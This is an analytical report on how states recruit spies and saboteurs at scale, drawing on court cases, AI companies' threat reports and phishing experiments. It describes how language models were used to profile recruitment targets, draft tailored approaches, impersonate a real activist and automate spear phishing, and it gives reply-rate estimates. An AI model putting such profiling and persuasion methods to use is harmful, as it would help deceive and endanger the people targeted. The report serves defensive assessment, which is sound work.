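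One case, followed from first message to sentencing, shows how the errands grow. Elimelech Stern, a religious student from Beit Shemesh, owed about 70,000 shekels and had bought a smartphone to look into cryptocurrency. On Telegram he met "Anna Elena", supposedly a Canadian campaigning against traffic accidents, who offered him $20 for each poster he put up, Israel National News reports. The 150 posters turned out to show a bloodied hand and a message about murdered children. Stern paid another man 1,800 shekels, roughly $500, to hang them in Tel Aviv. At the agreed rate, he would have earned $3,000.

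Anna then had Stern collect a new phone buried in Haifa, hide cash, and prepare a threatening parcel. She offered him $500 for every car window he broke at a demonstration, $3,000 for every car he burned and $7,000 for a forest fire. When he refused to commit arson, she asked whether he would shoot someone for $75,000, and he refused that too. He admitted under interrogation that he knew he was helping an enemy and had stayed in touch for the money. Prosecutors indicted him in July 2024 and later asked for seven years. The court sentenced him to three, for contact with a foreign agent and conspiracy to issue threats, according to Ynet's *Beit Shemesh yeshiva student who spied for Iran sentenced to three years*.

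Haaretz called most of the detainees "clueless" and wrote that they thought they were answering genuine job offers. Stern was not clueless for long, so ignorance may better explain why people accept the first errand than why they accept later ones.

### How many get caught, and how many plots fail

According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said it had thwarted 120 Iranian spying incidents in 2025 and that 25 people had faced charges. It also said that plots to use Israelis had risen by 400 per cent in 2024 and by another 400 per cent in 2025, which, taken literally, is a 25-fold increase in two years. If the percentages refer to the same incidents as the 120, there were about 24 in 2024 and five in 2023. But some of the increase may be due to the Shin Bet looking harder, and it gave no number for the plots it missed.

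For Russia there is at least a partial failure rate. The first edition of ICCT's *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* covered 110 incidents. Perpetrators carried out 89 of these and the authorities foiled 21, or 19 per cent, according to a news article on the study, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*. The true figure could be higher or lower, because police may keep a foiled plot quiet and an unexplained fire may never be traced to Moscow. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, whereas ICCT attributes only 15 incidents there to Russia over four years. A plot that is carried out can also fail. Two men who travelled from Spain to Lithuania in 2024 to burn military equipment could not get it to light.

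Nobody knows how many recruits there are, so the share who get caught can't be calculated. ICCT has identified only 172 people for 151 incidents, although about nine in ten of the known perpetrators worked with at least one other person. Some groups were responsible for several incidents, which explains part of the shortfall, but many participants are probably still unknown. Arrests came quickly in the cases that reached court, partly because those are the cases the police solved.

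Israel's courts are also slow. Of the nearly 100 people arrested, only eight had been sentenced by October 2026, most of them for contact with a foreign agent, a lesser offence than espionage. The heaviest sentence was 13 and a half years. The often quoted total of 197 indictments since 7 October 2023 covers everyone accused of spying or serving the enemy, including people with no link to Iran. Counts limited to cases linked to Iran are lower, with 60 or more people charged.

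Arrests have nevertheless continued. In early December 2026, Israel announced the arrest of six more people in their twenties, one of them a soldier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran*. Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) describes photography errands and a Telegram group for "agents" that closely resemble those of 2024.

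The recruiters lose little when the police catch someone. They are abroad, have usually never met the recruit, and can find a replacement by sending another message. When Stern, who was worried about going to prison, asked whether to put a knife in the parcel, Anna told him to include it. Privet Bot wanted to approve Earl's next fire in advance, mainly so that it would be a better fire. Using travellers who leave at once does reduce the risk of arrest, but it also helps Russia deny involvement.

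The analyst Oded Ailam told Iran International that for Tehran even a one per cent success rate from a thousand messages would be worth it. His figure was an illustration, and real rates may be far lower. Grey Zone, Wagner's mouthpiece on Telegram, had more than 500,000 subscribers and ran at least eight recruitment adverts in 2023 and 2024. Even if all 172 people in ICCT's data had come through the channel, only about one subscriber in 2,900 would have become a known perpetrator. Most came by other routes, so the real rate for known recruits is much lower. The adverts were still worthwhile, since each costs almost nothing and one reply could lead to a £1.3 million fire.

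### Why stealing secrets is harder

Almost anyone can burn a warehouse, so an intelligence service that wants one burned can recruit from the whole population. If one person in 10,000 would do it for a stranger, messaging a million people would yield about 100 recruits. If one in 10,000 would also steal a particular file, but only 500 people can open it, the expected number of recruits is 0.05, and messaging the same 500 people again will not raise it much. The service has to make each of them more likely to agree, which usually takes slow, personal work that it can skip when recruiting for errands like arson.

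Mass recruitment does occasionally reach someone with access to secrets. Haaretz found no such person among the detainees it covered, but Fox News mentions an Iron Dome reservist who allegedly received $1,000. Cohen and Ben Kimon (2026) report in *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran* that the accused man's Iranian contact asked him to recruit another soldier. In Britain, one of Earl's contacts said he was a serving member of the armed forces and offered to get information. Israel drafts most of its young people, so a campaign aimed at 20-year-olds short of money will reach soldiers even if it doesn't target them. A far smaller share of people have access to a given company's secrets.

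That offer also shows how hard secrets are to check. Earl's paymasters could watch the warehouse burn on video, and EL could refuse to pay for two seconds of film. But someone who knows the subject has to examine any military information, because a stranger who wants quick money has a strong incentive to invent it. That checking is part of the handling that the errand campaigns mostly avoid.

Most valuable sources also have to keep spying for years, as Ana Montes did, because each report adds to their value. A service that withholds pay and shows no concern when its recruits are arrested will not keep anyone that long. Many secrets also lose value once the spying is discovered, because the victim can change a code, move a unit or abandon a plan.

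Disposable recruits are most useful for stealing secrets that keep their value after the theft is discovered. Model weights, for example, need to be copied only once. The company can dismiss the thief and tighten its controls the next morning, but the intelligence service still has the model. The service would have to find one of the few people able to copy the file, but it would not need to keep that person safe for years, and it could afford to offer far more than $20 a poster.

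### Adverts, bots and people

Much of the scale in these campaigns comes from ordinary broadcasting. One post on Grey Zone reached as many people as 500,000 separate messages would have, and those who were interested wrote in. Recruits also did much of the recruiting. Stern hired two people, and Earl's single job offer led to four men travelling in a car.

Some of this recruitment is automated. In *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026), the security company Recorded Future describes a network called VIPEmployment, which it considers very likely to be an arm of Iran's intelligence ministry. Its Telegram channels openly claim to speak for Iranian intelligence, advertise paid work inside Israel and send applicants to a Telegram bot, an account run by software. Applicants already know who the employer is, so the advert has filtered out people unwilling to work for Iranian intelligence.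 The bot shows that the first contact is automated, but it is weak evidence about the later conversation, because such a bot can collect applications and send set replies while people do the rest.

Despite its name, Privet Bot seems to have been run by people. Someone behind the accounts complained about the quality of the fire, saw through some of Earl's boasts and told him what to do next. The judge wrote of "anonymous recruiter proxies". Anna Elena told Stern to buy a whole sheep when he could not find a sheep's head, then changed her mind and asked for a doll. She also checked his photographs of flower arrangements. A language model could hold conversations like these, so the messages alone do not prove that a person wrote them. But neither the British judges nor the reports on Stern's case attribute any of the messages to a language model, and a few people with phones and translation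 software could have written them.

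## What AI has been seen doing in real operations

Clearer evidence that recruiters use language models comes from the companies that run the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see what customers ask their models to do, and they publish reports on users they have banned for apparently working for a state. These reports are good evidence of what an operator wanted but weaker evidence of results, because the company sees a message being drafted but doesn't see the recipient's inbox. The cases in which real people wrote back therefore deserve the most weight.

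### Two cases in which people wrote back

Sometime between January and July 2026, Anthropic banned an operator in China who was trying to recruit sources in Syria, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The operator wanted information about Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China, who had joined the new Syrian army in units that Beijing regards as terrorist. The operator worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic.

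Separate software had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude, Anthropic's model, turned them into profiles in Chinese, noting who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. The operator picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom China's domestic security services could put under pressure. Claude scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian dialect to people who might have access to the Uyghur units. The operator offered to pay for reports on those units. Over several days, Claude translated replies as they came in, advised on the conversation and checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary. It then wrote up the results, which Anthropic suspects were going to a case officer.

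The model helped the operator spot and assess potential recruits and begin developing them. It took the place of a translator and a regional specialist, but a person still had to take part in the conversations. Anthropic does not say how many people the operator contacted and does not report that anyone took the money. It thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude refused several requests, including one to create fake personas on a large scale.

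Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, and not to any state. This operation went further in automating conversation. Its AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts from a cloned account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise this. The operators sent one invented news headline to more than 30 of them at once, and used some 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The agent kept its own memory files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing every session.

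Anthropic says recruitment was part of the aim, but does not report any recruits. The contacts also believed they were talking to a man they already knew, so their replies are poor evidence of how people would respond to a stranger.

### Drafts, translations and dossiers

Two fake consultancies, both apparently run from China, look more like the cover companies that approached Americans and Europeans. According to OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (June 2025), the operators of the first posed as a news outlet, a media company and a Turkish consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group. They used ChatGPT to write posts and profiles for X and to translate messages from Chinese into English for journalists, researchers and others. One message offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy, and others offered money for classified documents. Jun Wei Yeo's American writers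 received about $2,000 for an entire report, so the hourly offer was a warning sign.

GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that what looked like the operators' own marketing material advertised "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources". Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access. A contractor looking for customers has reasons to exaggerate, and OpenAI did not have enough evidence to judge whether the approaches worked.

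The other consultancy, Nimbus Hub Consulting, claimed to be in Hong Kong and had a website by May 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes emails that ChatGPT drafted for the firm, addressed to US state-level officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails offered easy, well-paid online consulting and were meant to get recipients onto a video call. For one email, an operator uploaded screenshots of the target's LinkedIn profile so that the model could refer to the person's career. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had replied, and could not tell whether the operators had sent the emails.

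Google has seen state-backed hackers prepare their approaches in much the same way. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers the last three months of 2025. APT42, an Iranian group, gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get a response. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. In one case that Google could trace from research to attack, a group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to search for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

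Other operators used models only to study people. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese intelligence unit that watches religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Its files cover Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong, and have a heading for anything that could serve as leverage. An operator linked to Iran automated the profiling of hundreds of people in Israel and in Jewish organisations abroad. Nothing connects these profiles to Iran's Telegram recruitment, which mostly accepted whoever answered, but they would help a service choose its targets more carefully.

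The most automated outreach in these reports was aimed at stealing logins. Anthropic found Russian-speaking hackers using AI to choose and register web domains, send phishing emails and detect who fell for them. It connects the hackers to a known Russian state group. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the system. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations and took mail from at least eight. Phishing is easier to automate than recruitment because the victim has to make only one mistake, and the software can detect at once whether it has worked.

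### A Russian research centre with genuine researchers

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the campaign "Dark Clark". The campaign's front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators appeared to control the centre through an invented identity. They hired people in the region to do research, apparently without mentioning Russia. OpenAI believes these employees "had no idea" whom they were working for.

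Like the people who wrote for the fake consultancies, these employees were unwitting consultants. But the Russians mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and, as far as OpenAI reports, were not after secrets. Much of what the centre published was the employees' own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to forge "leaked" documents.

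This shows that people will work for an employer who doesn't exist, but not that a model found or persuaded the staff. The model took over some of the office work, which may matter more than it sounds because paperwork takes up much of a case officer's time.

### North Koreans who get themselves hired

North Korea also gets inside companies by having its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false identities. The state then has an employee with legitimate access and does not have to persuade an existing one. According to the FBI warning *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026), there are thousands of these workers. Their wages help fund the government, including its nuclear weapons programme. The FBI also treats the workers as an insider threat because they may steal intellectual property.

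AI is well established in North Korean hiring fraud. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) has a chapter on North Korean workers who used AI to scale up the fraud. Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026) reports that the security firm Nisos later infiltrated a cell that used AI in job interviews. A laptop farm is a house or office in the United States where a helper keeps company laptops online so that the workers appear to be in the country.

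The scheme still needs many people. The independent researcher Hayden McKenzie talked his way into a cell's Slack workspaces and followed a new recruit called Jasmine through her first three weeks. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that she had no technical skills and had never had a job interview. The cell took her on as a "caller" because she spoke English, and within days a client's chief executive was interviewing her. Other members did the technical work.

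The FBI has seen the workers rely more on helpers as companies and police get better at catching them. They pay Americans to appear on camera, sit for interviews, verify false identities, and even give fingerprints or urine samples. They find some helpers through fake job adverts on well-known sites. Like Chinese and Iranian recruiters, they look for people in financial trouble. Some helpers have received threats of violence when they wanted to stop.

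Training staff to recognise fake recruiters therefore protects an employer against only one of the two routes. In the other, the North Korean worker is the applicant, so the checks that matter are those made before and after hiring.

### Photographs and live faces

In its affidavit on the 13 fake consulting websites, the FBI alleges that recruiters used AI-generated photographs. Anthropic found such pictures on many accounts in influence campaigns. Unlike a stolen photograph, a generated one has no original that an investigator could find. OpenAI, for example, traced the picture of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an invented academic in another Russian campaign, to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

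There is much less evidence of deepfake interviews, in which a recruiter wears someone else's face on a live video call. The user of one Nimbus Hub account asked ChatGPT how to install face-swapping software and said they wanted the live function. The user claimed to be a novice and asked for simple instructions, which ChatGPT took from the software's public website. OpenAI does not report that anyone used the software on a call. The cell that Nisos infiltrated used AI in interviews, but that could mean either help with the answers or a false face. The FBI's account of paid stand-ins suggests that a real person is still worth the money. For now, a video call may expose some fake recruiters, but it is not a reliable check, because the person on screen may be real and working for somebody else.

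### More approaches, better language or less work?

In *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues from the *Operation "VAGue Focus"* case that AI tools can increase "the speed, scale, and possibly the success" of Chinese recruitment. The published cases support the claim about speed much better than the claims about scale and success.

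| Operation | Date | What the model did | People contacted | Did anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary Advisory Group (China) | Published June 2025 | Wrote profiles, translated approaches | Unknown | Unknown |
| APT42 (Iran) | Late 2025 | Researched targets, devised personas, translated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nimbus Hub (China) | Published February 2026 | Drafted tailored emails | Unknown, possibly nobody | No sign of it |
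| Recruitment in Syria (China) | January–July 2026 | Profiled targets, wrote in dialect, translated replies, gave advice | Not stated | Yes |
| Cloned activist (Iranian exiles) | Published September 2026 | Imitated a real person in conversation | More than 30 for one message | Yes |

The best-supported change is that operators can use models to write in languages they know badly or not at all. In the Syrian case, the model did much more than correct grammar. In an earlier case described by OpenAI, a hacking group had only asked for variations on a recruitment message it had already written. An intelligence service can now approach people without having an officer who speaks their language.

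Models also save staff time, but mostly on research and paperwork. The Chinese religious-affairs office is the clearest example. However, OpenAI's February report describes an effort by Chinese law enforcement to silence critics at home and abroad that used AI models and still needed at least hundreds of staff to run thousands of fake accounts. Recruiters would save the most by automating correspondence, but the operator in the Syrian case saved only the cost of specialists and apparently still took part in every conversation. Only the exile group seems to have let AI do much of the talking, although Cambodian romance scammers have also used a chatbot for their first exchanges with victims.

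There is no good evidence yet that AI has increased the number of approaches. The German count dates from 2017 and MI5's covers several years, so neither can show a recent rise. Iranian plots to use Israelis multiplied in 2024 and 2025, but Telegram broadcasts and recruits bringing in other recruits could explain that increase without language models.

But AI companies might miss a large campaign. Each can see only how its own models are used, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that operators increasingly combine several models. A model that an intelligence service downloads and runs on its own computers sends no record to any company, and states already use such models. The Chinese law-enforcement effort ran AI systems locally, most of them Chinese. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the intelligence service, but the finished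 platform ran on a local model, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it.

The AI companies' reports probably include too few mass campaigns, partly because refusals can push operators toward other models. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the same user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. Claude refused to produce personas in bulk, which a mass recruiter would need. An operator planning a careful approach to a few people can often use a commercial model, while one planning to approach thousands has more reason to use an open model.

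In February 2026, Google had not yet seen state-backed groups gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models, though that edition is mainly about hacking. Spy recruiters could do the same, since these tools can also find people and write to them.

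Recruiters who use a model that AI companies can't monitor still have to contact their targets, and employers can count the approaches their staff report each year. A sudden rise in reports would be a better sign of mass outreach than anything an AI company can see. A steady count would be harder to interpret, because people may not report messages that no longer look suspicious.

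## Estimating the first step: who answers a tailored message

An employer can count reported approaches to learn how often strangers write to its staff. To judge what the approaches achieve, an assessor also needs the reply rate, the share of people who answer a first message. Intelligence services do not publish theirs. The nearest substitutes come from security researchers, who send fake phishing emails and count the clicks, and from ordinary recruiters.

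### Where the figure of 54 per cent comes from

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether software could carry out spear phishing entirely without human help. They recruited 101 people through university email lists and flyers around campuses, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. The team then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and sent each group a different kind of email containing a link.

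The control group received ordinary spam, which the team had toned down until mail programs let it through. A second group received a single email, written by human experts, inviting students from any discipline to join research projects. For the third group, software working alone looked up each volunteer on the web, wrote a profile and gave it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which wrote an individual email. The last group's emails came from the same software, but a person checked each one and could correct it before it went out.

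In the control group, 12 per cent clicked on the link, compared with 54 per cent for the experts' email, 54 per cent for the fully automated emails and 56 per cent for the automated emails with human edits. The software's profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. In another 8 per cent it found the right person but little of use, and in 4 per cent it described somebody else. The human checkers changed the text of about half the emails, usually by a word or two, and the click-through rate was only 2 percentage points higher than without them.

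*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the version published in June 2026, gives the same rates for the same 101 people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an old model by then, so the experiment is best read as a record of what software could already do in 2024. Heiding and colleagues also used the results to build a cost and profit model, which favours full automation.

### Why a recruiter should not expect 54 per cent

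The volunteers had agreed to receive email. The team told them that it would use their background details to send targeted marketing messages, without mentioning phishing or click tracking. An email about research in a volunteer's own field was therefore close to what that person had signed up for, whereas an engineer contacted by an unknown consultancy has not agreed to receive any messages.

The groups were also small. In a group of 25, an observed rate of 54 per cent means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. The experiment could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the automated emails and the experts' email, in either direction.

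University samples show high click rates even without AI. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes an experiment in which 1,350 students received ordinary phishing emails, and 55 per cent of them clicked. The rate was 42 per cent for an email in the name of the university's IT department and 78 per cent for one about Quadmania, a campus festival. Students can therefore click at Heiding's rate on messages that nobody tailored to them. The low rate in Heiding's control group shows that the message still matters, but the audience may matter as much.

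Fewer people will probably reply to a message than click a link in it, because a reply takes a few minutes rather than a second and confirms to a stranger that the address works and the subject is of interest. But employers spend years teaching staff to distrust links, and hardly any tell them not to answer recruiters. Some people who would never click a strange link will happily write back to a headhunter, so a click-through rate is not a strict upper limit on replies.

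After signing up, only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the click rate among people who read their email may be higher than 54 per cent. An assessor should not adjust the rate upward for this, because a spy recruiter also writes to accounts that nobody checks.

### What happens with people at work

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger and less willing sample. The researchers worked with the security team of a large American university, which regularly sends its workforce fake phishing emails as an exercise. All 9,129 recipients were employees, including 3,193 in student jobs. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three briefs: a supervisor's request about professional development, an announcement about glasses for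 a solar eclipse, and an offer of remote work from an unknown colleague.

Across all three subjects, 12.2 per cent of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and 10.9 per cent on the professional's. GPT-4's advantage came almost entirely from the eclipse email. The subject affected clicks far more than who wrote the email. About 21 per cent clicked when the request seemed to come from their supervisor, but fewer than 5 per cent clicked on the job offer, and only about 1 per cent went on to enter details.

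The job offer is the closest of the three to a spy's approach. It was least successful with supervisors, only three of whom clicked out of the 444 who received it. Across the whole exercise, 27 of the 201 people in IT and information security clicked on something, slightly more than average. An outside recruiter might do worse, because every email came from an internal address. Among 34 people who had entered details and later filled in a questionnaire, that address was the strongest reason for trusting the message. On the other hand, fake job offers are the most common phishing scam at that university, so many recipients had probably seen one before.

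None of these emails drew on what the sender could find out about each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared personalized and generic emails in a test on the 7,741 employees of a German technical university. The researchers found public information online for 4,010 employees. For 3,310 of these, language models running on the researchers' own hardware read up to five web pages, wrote a short profile, chose a suitable sender from a prepared list and composed an email. Most of the other employees received one of two generic emails, either a password reset written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. A senior researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 more people by hand, using the same kind of information and the same senders, with five minutes for research and two for writing per email.

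The generic emails got clicks from 4.1 per cent of recipients when a person wrote them and 3.7 per cent when a model did. The automated tailored emails got clicks from 10.0 per cent, and the researcher's tailored emails got clicks from 24.2 per cent, or 24 clicks from the 99 emails that arrived.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, automated tailoring nearly doubled the click rate among people with public information about them. About 6 per cent of the 600 such people who were sent generic emails clicked. The researchers conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate, and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of them work, gives the increase as 2.4 times. Both figures overstate the effect because only people with public information received tailored emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less in general.

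Tailoring hardly helped with people who had the most information about them online. They clicked on about 6 per cent of the tailored emails, against 12 or 13 per cent for people with less online. Czybik and colleagues traced part of the difference to the models, which tended to paraphrase long profiles vaguely but keep the details of short ones. Well-known researchers may also be warier, or more used to unexpected invitations. Better models can probably correct the vagueness, so senior staff with long public records should not count on this protection.

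The German rates probably underestimate the response an attacker with better tools would get. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and the university had warned everyone a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also had the university's spam filter let every message through, but this probably raised the rates very little, because the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

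Company simulations give similar results with a wider spread. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports human click rates of roughly 9 to 20 per cent in controlled simulations. Czybik and colleagues cite a study of 36,699 people in which more than 30 per cent of recipients clicked on some generic AI-written emails, particularly in smaller companies. The rate can therefore vary by a factor of three depending on a company's habits, its size and how hard the email is to recognise as phishing.

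The newest paper, *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), examines why some tailored messages work. Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 working Americans eight simulated emails each, written by GPT-4o with increasing amounts of detail about the person's job. People said they would open the link 32 per cent of the time when the email named only their workplace, and 43 per cent when it also mentioned a colleague and a shared project. Wrong details made people less willing to open the link, as when an email told someone who does not write lesson plans to bring theirs.

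These percentages cannot be used to estimate replies, because the participants knew that the emails were fake and had no real inbox to protect. The comparison between levels of detail is more useful. When participants declined to click, they said they would report the message 37 per cent of the time at the lowest level of detail and 28 per cent at the highest, where they more often chose simply to delete it. If real staff behave the same way, better-tailored approaches will get more replies, and employers will receive fewer reports of them.

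### Fair and unfair comparisons with human writers

| Study | Recipients | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 54% (tailored to each person) |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 university workers | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic emails | 4,331 university workers | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues, tailored emails | 3,410 university workers | 24.2% | 10.0% |

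Heiding's comparison is the least fair because the experts had to write one email for 25 people, while the software wrote to each person separately. It shows that emails tailored to each person by a machine can match a good general email by experts, but an expert who spent half an hour on each volunteer might have done better.

Bethany's comparison is a fair test of writing, because both writers worked from the same brief and the researchers matched the sender, subject and degree of urgency. But each writer produced only one email per subject, so the experiment compares six texts, and a different professional might have written a better eclipse email.

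Czybik's study is the fairest test of tailoring, because the researcher and the models worked with the same sort of material. The researcher did much better than the models. But the researcher was a single phishing specialist writing to 99 people, whose true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 per cent. The models were also weak, and in a small trial ChatGPT produced better profiles than they had.

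Results for human writers vary so much that any single comparison is shaky. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, with 112 participants and the same wording at sign-up. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates in that experiment reached up to 79 per cent for emails by human experts and up to 44 per cent for GPT-4's. A year later the experts' rate was 54 per cent. Their skill had presumably not declined, so much of the drop must come from differences in the emails and volunteers.

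These experiments suggest that language models write a generic message as well as a professional does, and that in 2025 cheap models were worse than a skilled person at tailoring one. None of the experiments used a model released in 2026, and the gap in tailoring has probably narrowed since. Despite the gap, the software got more clicks by emailing more people. It got 330 clicks from 3,310 people, while the researcher got 24 after spending nearly 12 hours on the emails.

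### What recruiters get

LinkedIn data avoid the problem with clicks, because recipients there decide whether to deal with a person. *LinkedOut?* (Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill, 2024) studied racial discrimination using more than 400 fictitious American profiles of young men in ordinary office jobs, with software-generated faces. About 20,000 real users each received two connection requests from these profiles, four weeks apart and without any message. Users accepted 26 per cent of the requests from profiles with a white face and 23 per cent of those from profiles with a black face.

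So about a quarter of professionals let a stranger who did not exist into their network. The targets came from LinkedIn's suggestions and mostly lived nearby, which probably raised the acceptance rate. In a separate test, people were no more likely to think the generated faces were computer images than to think real photographs were. LinkedIn blocked only eight of the profiles during the first stage. Before the second stage, the researchers gave half the profiles a new photograph showing a man of the other race. Contacts blocked or dropped these profiles no more often than the unchanged ones, so few people seem to look closely at a contact after accepting one.

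Fewer people reply to a recruiter's message than accept the connection request. The best figures on replies come from companies that sell outreach software and have an interest in making outreach look worthwhile. Expandi's *LinkedIn Outreach Benchmarks for Staffing & Recruiting* (2026) found that 18.9 per cent of the people who accept a recruiter's request reply to a later message, or about 6.9 of every 100 people a recruiter approaches. Overloop (2026), another vendor, gives the size of Expandi's sample as 13.2 million connection requests between May 2025 and April 2026. Recruiters got replies more often than any other group of senders. Senders from software companies, many of whom were presumably selling something, got replies from only 8.8 per cent of the people who accepted their requests.

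In Expandi's data, the reply rate across all industries for the short notes that can accompany connection requests fell from 3.5 per cent in May 2025 to 2.2 per cent in April 2026, although people accepted requests about as often as before. The data do not show why. People may have stopped answering these notes because automated ones have become so common. If so, a spy service that automates its notes would face the same problem.

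Paid messages to people outside one's network, which LinkedIn calls InMail, seem to get a higher response rate. TestGorilla, a company that sells hiring tests, warns that published averages range from under 5 to 25 per cent and that most pages quoting them cite one another. The only current figure from LinkedIn itself is in an announcement quoted by SourceCon, a website for recruiters, which says that LinkedIn warns senders whose response rate falls below 13 per cent on 100 or more messages in two weeks. That threshold is not an average, but LinkedIn is unlikely to have chosen one that most honest recruiters fail to meet.

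Reply rates also depend heavily on who receives the message. LinkedIn analysed tens of millions of these messages from 2020 and 2021 and found that members who had marked themselves as open to work were 75 per cent more likely to respond, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources staff. Applied to Expandi's reply rate of 6.9 per cent, that increase would give about 12 per cent. A recruiter who writes only to people who have just lost their jobs should expect more replies than one who writes to a whole company.

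### Choosing a range

The range below is for direct messages to people who do not know the sender. The central estimate is based on three measurements of different things that happen to give similar results. In Bethany's study, 4.7 per cent of recipients clicked on the job offer. In the LinkedIn experiment, 23 to 26 per cent accepted a fake profile, which implies a reply rate of 4 to 5 per cent if they answer as often as people who accept a recruiter. Genuine recruiters get a reply rate of 6.9 per cent. An intelligence service using a made-up consultancy will probably do slightly worse than genuine recruiters, so 5 per cent is a reasonable central estimate.

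At a 5 per cent reply rate, the 20,000 British approaches MI5 reported would have produced about 1,000 replies. That is half the number assumed earlier, so the estimated time spent on correspondence also halves, to 20,000 hours.

These reply rates include refusals. They are also measured per message, and a service with many personas can write to the same engineer more than once. In the company experiment in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 14,733 employees each received eight fake phishing emails over 15 months, and a determined recruiter could keep up the same pace. If each of eight messages had an independent 5 per cent chance of an answer, about a third of the recipients would answer at least one. The real share would be lower, because someone who has ignored seven recruiters will probably ignore the eighth.

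| Reply rate | When it fits | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 2% | Specialists who hear from recruiters all the time, or messages that look mass-produced | Replies to notes on LinkedIn had fallen to 2.2% by April 2026, according to Expandi; about 1% of recipients entered details after the job offer sent by Bethany and colleagues |
| Middle: 5% | A plausible message to an employee who is not looking for work | 4.7% clicked on that job offer; acceptance of fake profiles and recruiters' reply rates together imply 4–5%; genuine recruiters get 6.9% |
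| High: 20% | Carefully chosen candidates, job seekers, or tailoring as good as an expert's | 24% clicked on the emails that a researcher tailored for Czybik and colleagues; Overloop lists 10–25% as the average for paid LinkedIn messages |

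## From a reply to a favour: experiments on trust and persuasion

At a reply rate of 5 per cent, a recruiter who writes to 1,000 people gets about 50 answers, some of which are refusals. Turning one of the others into a source takes weeks or months of conversation. Software could save the most labour at this stage, so it matters how well language models keep up a long conversation and what people will do for them at the end of it. Researchers can't test this by recruiting spies, because no ethics board would allow it. The closest substitute is the romance scam, in which a stranger befriends someone by text message over several weeks and then steers them into a fake investment.

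### Inside the scam companies

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking victims who had worked under threat of violence. The other 30 were more senior and included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers also spoke to five scam victims.

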